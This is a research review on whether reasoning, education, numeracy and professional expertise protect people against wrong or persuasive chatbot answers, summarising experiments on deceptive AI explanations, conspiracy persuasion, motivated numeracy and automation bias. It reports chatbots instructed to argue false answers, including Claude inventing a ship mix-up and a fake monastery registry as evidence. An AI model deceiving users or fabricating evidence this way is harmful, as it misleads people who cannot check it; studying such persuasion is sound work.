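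The same experiments suggest that answering well unaided does not make people more resistant to persuasion. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate on those questions before they talked to anyone, but they were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40). A simple count of right answers could easily have made them look more resistant, because they started out more accurate. Self-ratings are a rough measure of knowledge and don't directly measure intelligence.

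## Does reasoning ability help when the chatbot argues for a wrong answer?

The bat-and-ball problem contains everything a person needs to solve it, but many of the questions people ask chatbots depend on facts that aren't in the question. If a chatbot says that Charles Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle* and gives a plausible reason, thinking hard about the reason won't settle the matter. People need to know the name of Darwin's ship already or look it up.

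### Errors that need outside facts

In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 354 people answered ten two-choice questions for money while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned Claude to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that their chat partner's input might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

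When Claude had to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, it wrote that he sailed on HMS *Endeavour*. It said that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship, and that people mix up the names because Darwin wrote about beagles in his research. Claude had swapped the two ships, since Cook's was the *Endeavour*. The story is consistent, so only someone who already knew about one of the ships could have seen the mistake.

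Asking good questions doesn't always help either, because a chatbot that invents a claim can also invent evidence for it. In another conversation, Claude had to argue that Luther was the first name of the man who began the German Reformation, and it mentioned historical documents that called him "Luther Martin". The participant asked which documents, as a careful reasoner should, and Claude made up a monastery registry in Erfurt and some early letters.

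A separate group of 180 people took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of the questions right. With Claude, participants got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The average of these is 68.8%, so people did no better with Claude than without it. If they had been good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, they should have gained more from the sound arguments than they lost to the unsound ones. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, the average was 70.7%, compared with 75.3% for people working alone.

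With practice, participants seemed to get better at telling Claude's right arguments from its wrong ones, although this analysis was exploratory. Over the ten questions, the share who accepted its wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who accepted its right ones did not reliably fall. Catching Claude in an error may have helped. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Knowing the answer to one question may therefore protect people on later questions they can't answer, but the drop covers right and wrong advice together and could partly reflect general distrust of Claude. Liu and colleagues left the role of cognitive style to future research.

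### An experiment with deceptive explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured cognitive reflection in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 Americans to each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while the other also saw an explanation. Both groups received some correct and some wrong verdicts.

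The explanations came from GPT-3, an early large language model. To produce deceptive ones, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because" for a false headline, or had it explain why a true headline was false. They filtered the results for relevance and repetition, which left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. During the task, participants rated their knowledge of each headline's topic. Afterwards, they answered three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test and six about their trust in the AI system.

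The table shows the average final ratings that follow from the regression coefficients.

| AI feedback | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

When the chatbot gave a wrong verdict and explained it, people rated false headlines as slightly more believable than true ones. Both average ratings were below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the typical participant had become unsure about the false headlines but did not believe them. Wrong verdicts misled people significantly more with an explanation than without one.

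Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Honest explanations shifted ratings of true headlines by 0.54 points on average and ratings of false headlines by 0.39. Deceptive explanations shifted them by 0.40 and 0.29 points more. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or more emotional, as false news often is. A simpler possible reason is that people who already doubt a false headline have little room to change their rating when the AI agrees with them, and much more when it disagrees. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it does not show that falsehoods are more convincing in themselves.

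When another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, the explanations made no significant difference. Wrong verdicts alone made people rate false statements well above true ones (3.48 against 2.43). Perhaps people knew too little about the trivia to doubt a wrong verdict, even without an explanation.

### Did reflective people resist?

Cognitive reflection made no significant difference to the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. A wrong verdict alone raised the rating of a false headline by 0.71 points for an average participant and by an estimated 0.61 points for someone one standard deviation higher in reflection. With an explanation, the figures were 1.03 and 1.06 points. Chance could easily have produced this pattern (p = 0.20 and p = 0.15), though it is also what one would expect if reflection helped a little against bare verdicts and explanations cancelled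 the benefit.

Reflection may still give some protection, even though the result isn't significant. These tests were exploratory, and three questions are a crude measure, since a participant can only score 0, 1, 2 or 3. But the standard errors limit how large that protection could be. Treating the two groups' estimates as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −0.1 to +0.15 points for the effect of an extra standard deviation of reflection on the damage from a wrong explanation. The damage was about 1.03 points, so a person one standard deviation more reflective may have avoided a tenth of it at best. Even if a better test doubled that figure, most of the damage would remain.

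That interval covers only false headlines, but discrimination also depends on how people rate true ones. After wrong explanations, the average participant rated false headlines 0.28 points higher than true ones, and an extra standard deviation of reflection reduced that error by only 0.06 points. Such a small effect is notable because more reflective people are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones in studies without AI. Danry and colleagues think people may have deferred to a system that seemed to be a fact-checker.

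In Shaw and Nave's first study, more intelligent people were much less likely to follow faulty advice on puzzles. Taken with the result above, this may mean that ability helps with puzzles but not with facts. However, the two experiments measured different traits and outcomes, and some of the apparent benefit in Shaw and Nave's study was probably skill at the puzzles. A proper test would give the same people both kinds of question.

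Trust in the AI system mattered more than reflection, as in Shaw and Nave's study. For false headlines, the effect of a wrong verdict rose from 0.81 points to 1.16 with one extra standard deviation of trust, and explanations did not significantly change this relationship. Again, participants answered the trust questions after the task, so relying on the system may have raised their trust in it.

### People who say they know the topic

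Danry and colleagues also report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines (β = 0.18, p = 0.02). This coefficient measures how much the relationship between knowledge and belief changes when a wrong verdict comes with an explanation, not how much knowledgeable people believed in the end.

Adding up all the relevant coefficients gives a milder result. After a correct verdict with an explanation, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge rated false headlines 0.18 points lower than the average participant. After a wrong verdict with an explanation, the difference was only 0.05 points. The deceptive explanations therefore removed most of their advantage, but did not leave them more convinced of false headlines than other people. They still rated true headlines 0.21 points higher, so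 if anything they remained somewhat better at separating true from false.

It is unclear how much of this reflects actual knowledge. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed. A familiar-sounding headline could also lead people both to believe it and to think they know the subject. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause, which they could have checked with a factual test on each topic.

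### Would teaching logic help?

The researchers classed some of the deceptive explanations as logically invalid, meaning that their conclusions could be false even if their premises were true. They estimated that a wrong verdict raised belief in a false headline by 0.92 points if its explanation was valid and by 0.57 if it was invalid, a significant difference (p = 0.02). For true headlines, they found no reliable difference. Kim and colleagues' participants showed similar partial resistance, accepting Theta's self-contradictory explanations less often than its consistent ones.

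Two features of the analysis weaken this result. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the study did not compare a valid and an invalid argument for the same headline, and the invalid ones may have been worse in other ways. Danry and colleagues also describe the analysis as covering only people who saw explanations, but the table reports all 11,780 ratings, so it is unclear exactly what was compared.

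Danry and colleagues see the result as a reason to teach people to recognise invalid arguments. The experiment didn't test such teaching, and the results suggest a limit to what it could achieve, because the valid arguments misled people most and checking an argument's logic doesn't reveal a false premise. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis because it uses two processes, lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography. Vaccine makers do use both, and if they also released vast amounts of greenhouse gas, the conclusion might well follow. The claim about emissions is false, but a person needs some knowledge of chemistry or industry to reject it.

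Teaching logic could even do some harm. Many of the honest explanations in the experiment were invalid too, although their verdicts were correct. A student who learned to reject every badly argued answer would reject those as well, and would become more suspicious but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Students should learn that a bad argument doesn't support its conclusion, but that the conclusion may still be true.

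Skill at spotting bad arguments may also become less useful as chatbots improve. Danry and colleagues acknowledge that newer models have surpassed GPT-3 and may be better at deceiving people. If newer models make fewer mistakes in logic, readers will have fewer to catch.

### Longer conversations and true facts

In a conversation, a chatbot can make far more claims than anyone has time to check. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 percentage points to the change in opinion. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims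 per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions.

Participants were apparently persuaded by the number of claims a model made, whether or not the claims were true. Telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The participants' opinions were on political questions with no correct answer, so being persuaded was not necessarily a mistake.

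*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used beliefs that were mostly false. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly, so on average the truth had no clear advantage. It may have had one in producing large changes, since arguments against the theory shifted 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

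Costello and colleagues conclude that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". Their third experiment suggests that even checking each claim would not have been enough to protect them. They told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and fact-checking confirmed that its claims became much more accurate. The chatbot still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. To resist that, a person has to know or find the missing context, which is harder than checking the chatbot's claims.

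Supplying the missing information can also undo the damage. After the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a warning that it may have used false information, then talked to a second chatbot that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Their reasoning ability stayed the same while the information they had changed.

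Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments to look for traits that predicted how easily the chatbot could change people's beliefs. They measured the total swing, which is how much a person's belief in the theory would rise if the chatbot argued for it plus how much it would fall if the chatbot argued against it. The average swing in the first experiment was about 26 points.

| Trait | Change in the swing |
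|---|---|
| Higher trust in AI | +5.4 points |
| More frequent use of AI | −4.2 points |
| More education | −1.6 points |

The effect of education is small, and its p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence given that the analysis tested many traits. Political affiliation, religiosity and age showed no reliable relationship. More importantly, the swing combines movement towards false beliefs with movement away from them. Educated people were slightly harder to persuade of anything, including the truth, so the result is not evidence that they were better at telling true claims from false ones. The same problem affected Jones and colleagues' finding that students with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade.

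The choice of model mattered much more than the user's education. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when told to argue for the conspiracy theory. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

Knowing that a chatbot may be set up to persuade also seems to help people resist it. In two experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade roughly halved political persuasion. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation cut the average shift in belief from 15.3 points to 3.3.

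### Doubting one's own judgement

People may also give in to an argument because they are unsure of their own view. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* compared 74 people aged 65 or over with 56 students. Participants judged the footbridge dilemma and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley, so that it kills one person instead of five. They rated how confident they were in their judgement and how difficult they had found it before seeing the chatbot's counterargument. After seeing it, 32% changed sides on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma.

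Participants who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides on it, and low confidence also predicted changing sides on the switch dilemma. Neither general trust in AI nor previous experience with language models predicted changing sides on either dilemma. This does not prove that doubt matters more than trust, because the researchers warn that their odds ratios are not comparable with one another, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of trust. Trust may also have mattered less than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because participants had to read the chatbot's argument aloud and could not simply copy an answer.

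People who are sure of an answer resist arguments against it just as firmly when the answer is wrong, so confidence helps them tell correct arguments from incorrect ones only if they tend to be surer when they are right. On factual questions, feeling unsure is often an accurate sign that one doesn't know the answer, so it is reasonable to listen to advice.

Older adults who changed sides on the footbridge dilemma had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests, including vocabulary and visual reasoning, although the overall difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The students showed no such pattern, and neither did the older adults on the switch dilemma. The idea that ability helps when a person can answer an argument by thinking alone fits the older adults' footbridge result but not their switch result, since neither dilemma depends on outside facts.

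## Do education and numeracy protect?

Few chatbot experiments compare people by education level, so most of the evidence on education comes from research on false news. Participants usually read a mix of true and false headlines and judge which are true. Someone who believes none of the headlines will avoid all the false ones, and the same applies to chatbot answers.

### Who believes false headlines?

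*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 such experiments in the United States, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements. It estimated discrimination and response bias separately, which most earlier research had not done. Participants were right about 68% of the time and did about equally well on true and false headlines, so on average they did not lean towards judging headlines true or false.

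Sultan and colleagues put age, education, politics and analytical thinking, measured by the Cognitive Reflection Test, into a single model. In their model, $d'$ is discrimination between true and false headlines, and $b$ is response bias, which is positive for people who lean towards answering "true" (the opposite sign to $c$). A person believes a share $\Phi(b + d'/2)$ of true headlines and $\Phi(b - d'/2)$ of false ones. For the average participant, $d'$ is 1.19 and $b$ is −0.03. The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the estimates.

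| | Change in $d'$ | Change in $b$ | True headlines believed | False headlines believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | – | – | 71% | 27% |
| One unit more education | +0.07 | +0.10 | 76% | 29% |
| One unit more analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 | 76% | 13% |
| One unit more age | +0.38 | −0.19 | 71% | 16% |

The sizes can be compared only roughly, because a unit of education may not be equivalent to a unit of analytical thinking, but the directions are clearer. More reflective people believed far fewer false headlines and no fewer true ones, which fully counts as protection. More educated people believed slightly more of both the false and the true headlines.

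The estimated link between education and discrimination has a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.00 to 0.13, so Sultan and colleagues report no credible effect. A small benefit is still quite possible, but a large one isn't, at least in this model.

Because the model includes cognitive reflection, it compares people who differ in schooling but have the same reflection score. Among such people, level of education adds little to predictions of how well they judge headlines. University may still help people judge news by making them more reflective, but that benefit would be counted in the model as an effect of reflection, not education.

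It is also unclear why reflective people do better. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people with higher reflection scores were better at telling misinformation from true information (an estimate of 0.30), with no credible change in this advantage under time pressure. If they did better because they stopped to think, hurrying them should have removed much of the advantage. Sultan and colleagues suggest several other possibilities, including that reflective people are better at recalling useful cues, such as whether a source is credible.

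Older people also did better than younger ones, although they tend to be less comfortable online. Sultan and colleagues suggest this may be because older people know more. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had a $d'$ about 0.60 higher than those from Lucid, another online platform. That difference is almost as large as the estimate for analytical thinking, so comparing participants across experiments can easily mislead.

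### Failing to think, or thinking for one's side

Researchers disagree about why people get politically charged facts wrong. One explanation is that people don't understand the evidence or don't think hard enough about it. If so, people who reason better should make fewer mistakes, and political opponents who reason well should agree more.

On the rival account, people use their reasoning to defend their side. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their trust. So it may make sense for individuals to believe what their group believes, even if the result is disastrous for everyone. Good reasoners have the same incentive and are better at finding arguments for the answer they want,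 so they should be the most polarised.

Kahan and colleagues tested the two accounts with 1,111 American adults, who first took a nine-question numeracy test. Each participant then saw the results of an invented study. In one version, the study asked whether banning concealed handguns in public affects crime. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, spell out the numbers:

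| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether crime was more likely to rise or fall in cities with a ban than in cities without one. One tempting shortcut is to look only at the cities with a ban, where crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Another is to look only at the cities where crime rose, of which 223 had a ban and 107 didn't. Both make it seem that the ban increased crime.

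The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban, or 75%, and in 107 of the 128 cities without one, or 84%. Cities with a ban therefore did better. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so that cities with a ban did worse. Two other versions used the same numbers for a cream that might cure or worsen a skin rash, a question on which political parties have no position.

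Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin cream version whatever their politics. On the handgun ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's side. Kahan and colleagues estimated that partisans who liked the correct answer were more likely to get it right than partisans who disliked it, by 25 percentage points among people who had got three numeracy questions right and by 45 points among those who had got seven right.

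Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people accepted the shortcut when it gave a welcome answer and did the arithmetic when it gave an unwelcome one. On this reading, numeracy helped people read welcome data but made no difference to how well they read unwelcome data, so the gap grew. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so even taken at face value, the effect could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

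### Later tests of motivated numeracy

Many researchers tried to repeat the finding. Some of the original researchers argued that the early failures used small, unrepresentative samples. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a nationally representative panel chosen by random sampling. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. The 2,355 participants saw the same numbers as Kahan's, applied to gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

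People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, by about the same amount whether the correct answer went against their politics or suited them (slopes of 0.110 and 0.111; p = 0.94 for the difference). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned in the opposite direction from the original result. Among people of below-average numeracy, accuracy was 19 points higher when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with only 2 points higher among the more numerate. This reversal was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

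Yu and Opfer also found no reliable sign that numeracy increased political bias in a preregistered test with 1,000 adults (p = 0.23). They cite a further replication by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 participants that found no general effect either. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) found that numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer confirmed their views. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Swedish study by Lind and colleagues found that numeracy reduced the bias.

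Successful and failed replications are hard to count because researchers disagree on what the effect is. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues report in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that they reproduced motivated numeracy in 746 people but found no extra polarisation among the highly numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues count the same study as a failed replication. The extra polarisation is what matters for whether numeracy protects, and Connor and colleagues agree with the sceptics on that point. However, Stagnaro and colleagues also mention a successful replication in Australia and several mixed results.

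Yu and Opfer did find a similar effect when they looked at participants' prior beliefs instead of their politics. Before showing the data, they asked people whether they expected gun control to reduce crime, or the cream to reduce rashes. More numerate people were better at reading data that agreed with their expectations, even for the skin cream. People may therefore engage in motivated numeracy to protect their beliefs rather than their political group.

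There are good reasons to doubt this version too. Yu and Opfer hadn't planned the analysis, and when Stagnaro and colleagues tested for the same pattern in their larger sample, they found no evidence of it (p = 0.80). In Yu and Opfer's data, more numerate participants were also less accurate than others whenever the correct answer was that crime or rashes had decreased, which participants' beliefs don't easily explain.

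The finding that has held up best is that people read data less accurately when the correct answer is politically unwelcome, though not on every topic. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic, and found no sign that Democrats and Republicans read them differently.

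The bias also depends on how hard the calculation is. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affects support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Some people may therefore fall back on their politics because they can't or won't work out the answer, which fits the first account better than the second. Yu and Opfer got a more modest result by drawing the same data as shaded lines, which raised accuracy from 43% to 56%. (Their abstract gives this as "75 percent greater accuracy", but 1.75 is the odds ratio.) The lines helped about as much with the skin cream as with gun control, so they made the problem easier but didn't specifically reduce political bias.

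### Reflective partisans

A weaker effect similar to motivated numeracy does appear in the headline data. Sultan and colleagues found that people were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, and that this bias was somewhat stronger among reflective people (an extra 0.16 in $b$). They advise caution because the effect is small and because large studies designed to find it have failed to do so.

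To check whether such a leaning would cancel the benefit of being reflective, the next table combines the relevant estimates for headlines that are one unit more or less congenial than average.

| Headlines believed | Average participant | One unit higher in analytical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| True and congenial | 82% | 89% |
| True and uncongenial | 59% | 57% |
| False and congenial | 35% | 22% |
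| False and uncongenial | 19% | 6% |

Reflective people were less likely to believe false headlines, including those that favored their own side. They were no more likely than anyone else to believe true headlines that were unfavorable to their side. The second account may describe a real tendency, but given these results, it isn't a reason to think that better reasoners are easier to fool.

### Education and chatbot advice

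There is much less evidence on education and chatbots. Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were slightly harder to persuade about conspiracy theories, whether the chatbot argued for or against them. In the headline experiments, by contrast, educated people believed slightly more. Both effects are small, and together they give little reason to think education makes people generally gullible or suspicious.

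Some experiments can't test education because their participants barely differ in it. Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, for example, used only psychology undergraduates. In other experiments, researchers recorded education but didn't test whether it mattered. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and participants were free to search the web. Two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which is enough variation for a useful comparison, but the researchers left education out of their models of who agreed with the chatbot and who answered correctly.

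In *But it sounded confident*, people rated their trust in a chatbot's medical advice, some of which was inaccurate. They trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less. People who rated their own health literacy higher gave slightly lower trust ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance (−0.11 per point, p = 0.23). This estimate also averages over accurate and inaccurate advice, so even a clear result would not have shown whether health-literate people are better at noticing which advice is wrong. Self-ratings may also not reflect people's actual health literacy.

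*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* surveyed 392 people and found no substantial demographic differences in how much they trusted chatbots with health questions, or in how well they could tell a chatbot's replies from those of human clinicians. The survey did not test whether people could tell if a reply was correct.

### Numeracy and chatbot advice

Direct tests of numeracy with chatbots seem to be rare. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested numeracy as part of a study of how well people can check the work of AI systems. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then answered it again. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly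 when asked directly beforehand. Afterwards, participants took tests of numeracy and logical reasoning.

More numerate people answered somewhat more accurately, but the correlation was 0.25, so differences in numeracy accounted for only about 6% of the differences in accuracy. Skill at judging logical arguments had a weaker correlation with accuracy (0.15), and a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test had no detectable correlation. When Recchia and colleagues controlled for the question's topic and other factors, numeracy no longer predicted any of their outcomes, including how far people moved towards GPT-3.5's answer, though some of these models failed to produce usable estimates.

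This is weak evidence against a large effect of numeracy, and the study was unlikely to detect a small one. Each participant saw only one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. The analysis also tested whether numerate people moved less towards GPT-3.5's answers in general, right or wrong, which was also a weakness of the analysis in Shaw and Nave's second study. And none of the four subjects has much to do with numbers; being able to convert fractions to percentages, for example, gives no obvious advantage in Lojban grammar.

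Numeracy would more plausibly help with answers that contain their own figures, such as Theta's self-contradictory reply about Brazil's population. In a harder case, a user might paste Kahan's table into a chatbot and be told that the ban increased crime, because crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and only 107 without one. A numerate user who can still see the table can notice that the chatbot ignored the totals. If the user had only asked whether gun control reduces crime, and the chatbot had given the same conclusion without the numbers, numeracy would not help because the user would have no figures to check.

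### Are chatbot answers like headlines?

Danry and colleagues' experiment with AI verdicts on headlines is the best evidence on whether the headline findings carry over. In that experiment, cognitive reflection made no significant difference to how much wrong verdicts misled people, although it was the strongest predictor in Sultan and colleagues' model.

One likely reason is that chatbot answers lack some of the cues that help people judge news. Sultan and colleagues found that discrimination was 0.44 higher when headlines appeared with their source. A reader who knows which newspapers are reliable can use that knowledge to judge a story on any subject. A chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same source, so knowing its reputation doesn't help people tell them apart. Links could restore the cue, as they partly did for Theta, but only for people who look at them.

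Politics and familiarity also matter less for everyday chatbot questions. Someone who asks about a tax deadline or a recipe usually has no side to defend, so in this respect the skin cream problem is a better model than the handgun ban problem. More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics, which is encouraging, but they had all the data in front of them. People asking about an unfamiliar subject have fewer beliefs to distort their judgement, but they also know less that would help them check the answer.

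Chatbot answers also differ from headlines because users ask for them and get them in a conversation. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Anderl and colleagues in which presenting information in a conversational format, rather than as static text, made it seem more credible and made people worse at detecting inaccuracies. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* argues that people who keep getting convenient, immediate answers may gradually put less effort into evaluating them. If so, a reflective person could start out careful and become less careful over time, which a half-hour experiment would miss.

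Chatbots are usually right, while almost all of the headline experiments used equal numbers of true and false items. This difference affects how much each trait would help people judge chatbot answers. The table assumes, unrealistically, that people accept right and wrong chatbot answers at the same rates at which they believed true and false headlines. It shows how often they would accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

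| | Half of the answers right | 90% of the answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 72% | 72% |
| One unit more education | 74% | 75% |
| One unit more analytical thinking | 82% | 77% |

The more reflective person does much better than the more educated one when half the answers are wrong. When 90% of answers are right, the two are only about two points apart, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and the educated person, who believes answers more readily, is usually right to do so. But the educated person still accepts 29% of the wrong answers, compared with 13% for the reflective person, and this difference matters more when mistakes are serious.

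## Does professional expertise protect?

Professionals know their own subject in more depth than the many subjects they studied at school, so radiologists might be hard to mislead about mammograms even if their education does little to protect them when they read the news. For decades, researchers have studied how professionals work with fallible machines, mostly systems much simpler than chatbots.

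### From cockpits to clinics

According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation. They later found it among doctors using clinical decision support, software that advises on matters such as diagnoses and prescriptions. They have also studied it in process control, where operators supervise a largely automated plant.

This research distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, such as overlooking a real fire that the detector missed. Most chatbot experiments measure only errors of commission, because they count how often people accept a wrong answer. But chatbots can cause errors of omission too. For example, a doctor who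 asks one for possible diagnoses may never think of the diagnosis it left out.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both commission errors, where people follow incorrect alerts, and omission errors, where they miss problems the software didn't flag. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with working without software, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. Omissions were somewhat more common than commissions, but the difference was significant only for simple prescriptions with interruptions. If the same is true of chatbots, experiments that count only the wrong answers people accept miss a large part of the harm.

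Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the older research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They also concluded that people become complacent, meaning they don't monitor an automated system closely enough, when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this.

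Experts can make beginners' mistakes partly because of inattention. A pilot who doesn't look at the fuel gauge can't use what they know about fuel. Someone reading a single chatbot answer has less to monitor than a pilot, but a doctor who consults a chatbot between patients may also have many demands on their attention.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also argue that the bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. They examine accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence systems. They are more hopeful about training than Parasuraman and Manzey, and think it can reduce the bias alongside better design and procedures. The two positions don't quite conflict, because training could reduce the bias without preventing it.

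In the same way, experts could be prone to automation bias, but less so than beginners. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies and reported that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, if clinicians working alone got 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. Experience with the task was one factor that affected the size of the bias.

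However, the evidence on experience is mixed. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for people who work in patient safety, summarises evidence that clinicians rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. But as they get used to the technology itself, they may start to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information from it. Both effects could apply to a doctor who has practised for 20 years and used the same software for the last five.

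### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The best-known comparison of experts and beginners comes from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

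| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions greatly reduced accuracy in every group, but very experienced radiologists were still correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. When the suggestions were right, the very experienced radiologists were at least as accurate as the others. If they had simply been more suspicious of the AI, they should have been less accurate in those cases.

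The percentages allow a rough estimate of $d'$, a measure of how well the radiologists distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. If every incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion counts as accepting that suggestion, $d'$ is about 0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. On this estimate, the inexperienced radiologists accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often. The true values are probably higher, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject the AI's category and then choose another wrong one.

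*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its error rate, 12 in 40, was also high. Nobody read the mammograms without the AI's suggestions. Very experienced radiologists would presumably have done better than less experienced ones without the AI too, so some of their advantage may come from skill at the task rather than resistance to the AI, as with intelligent people in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

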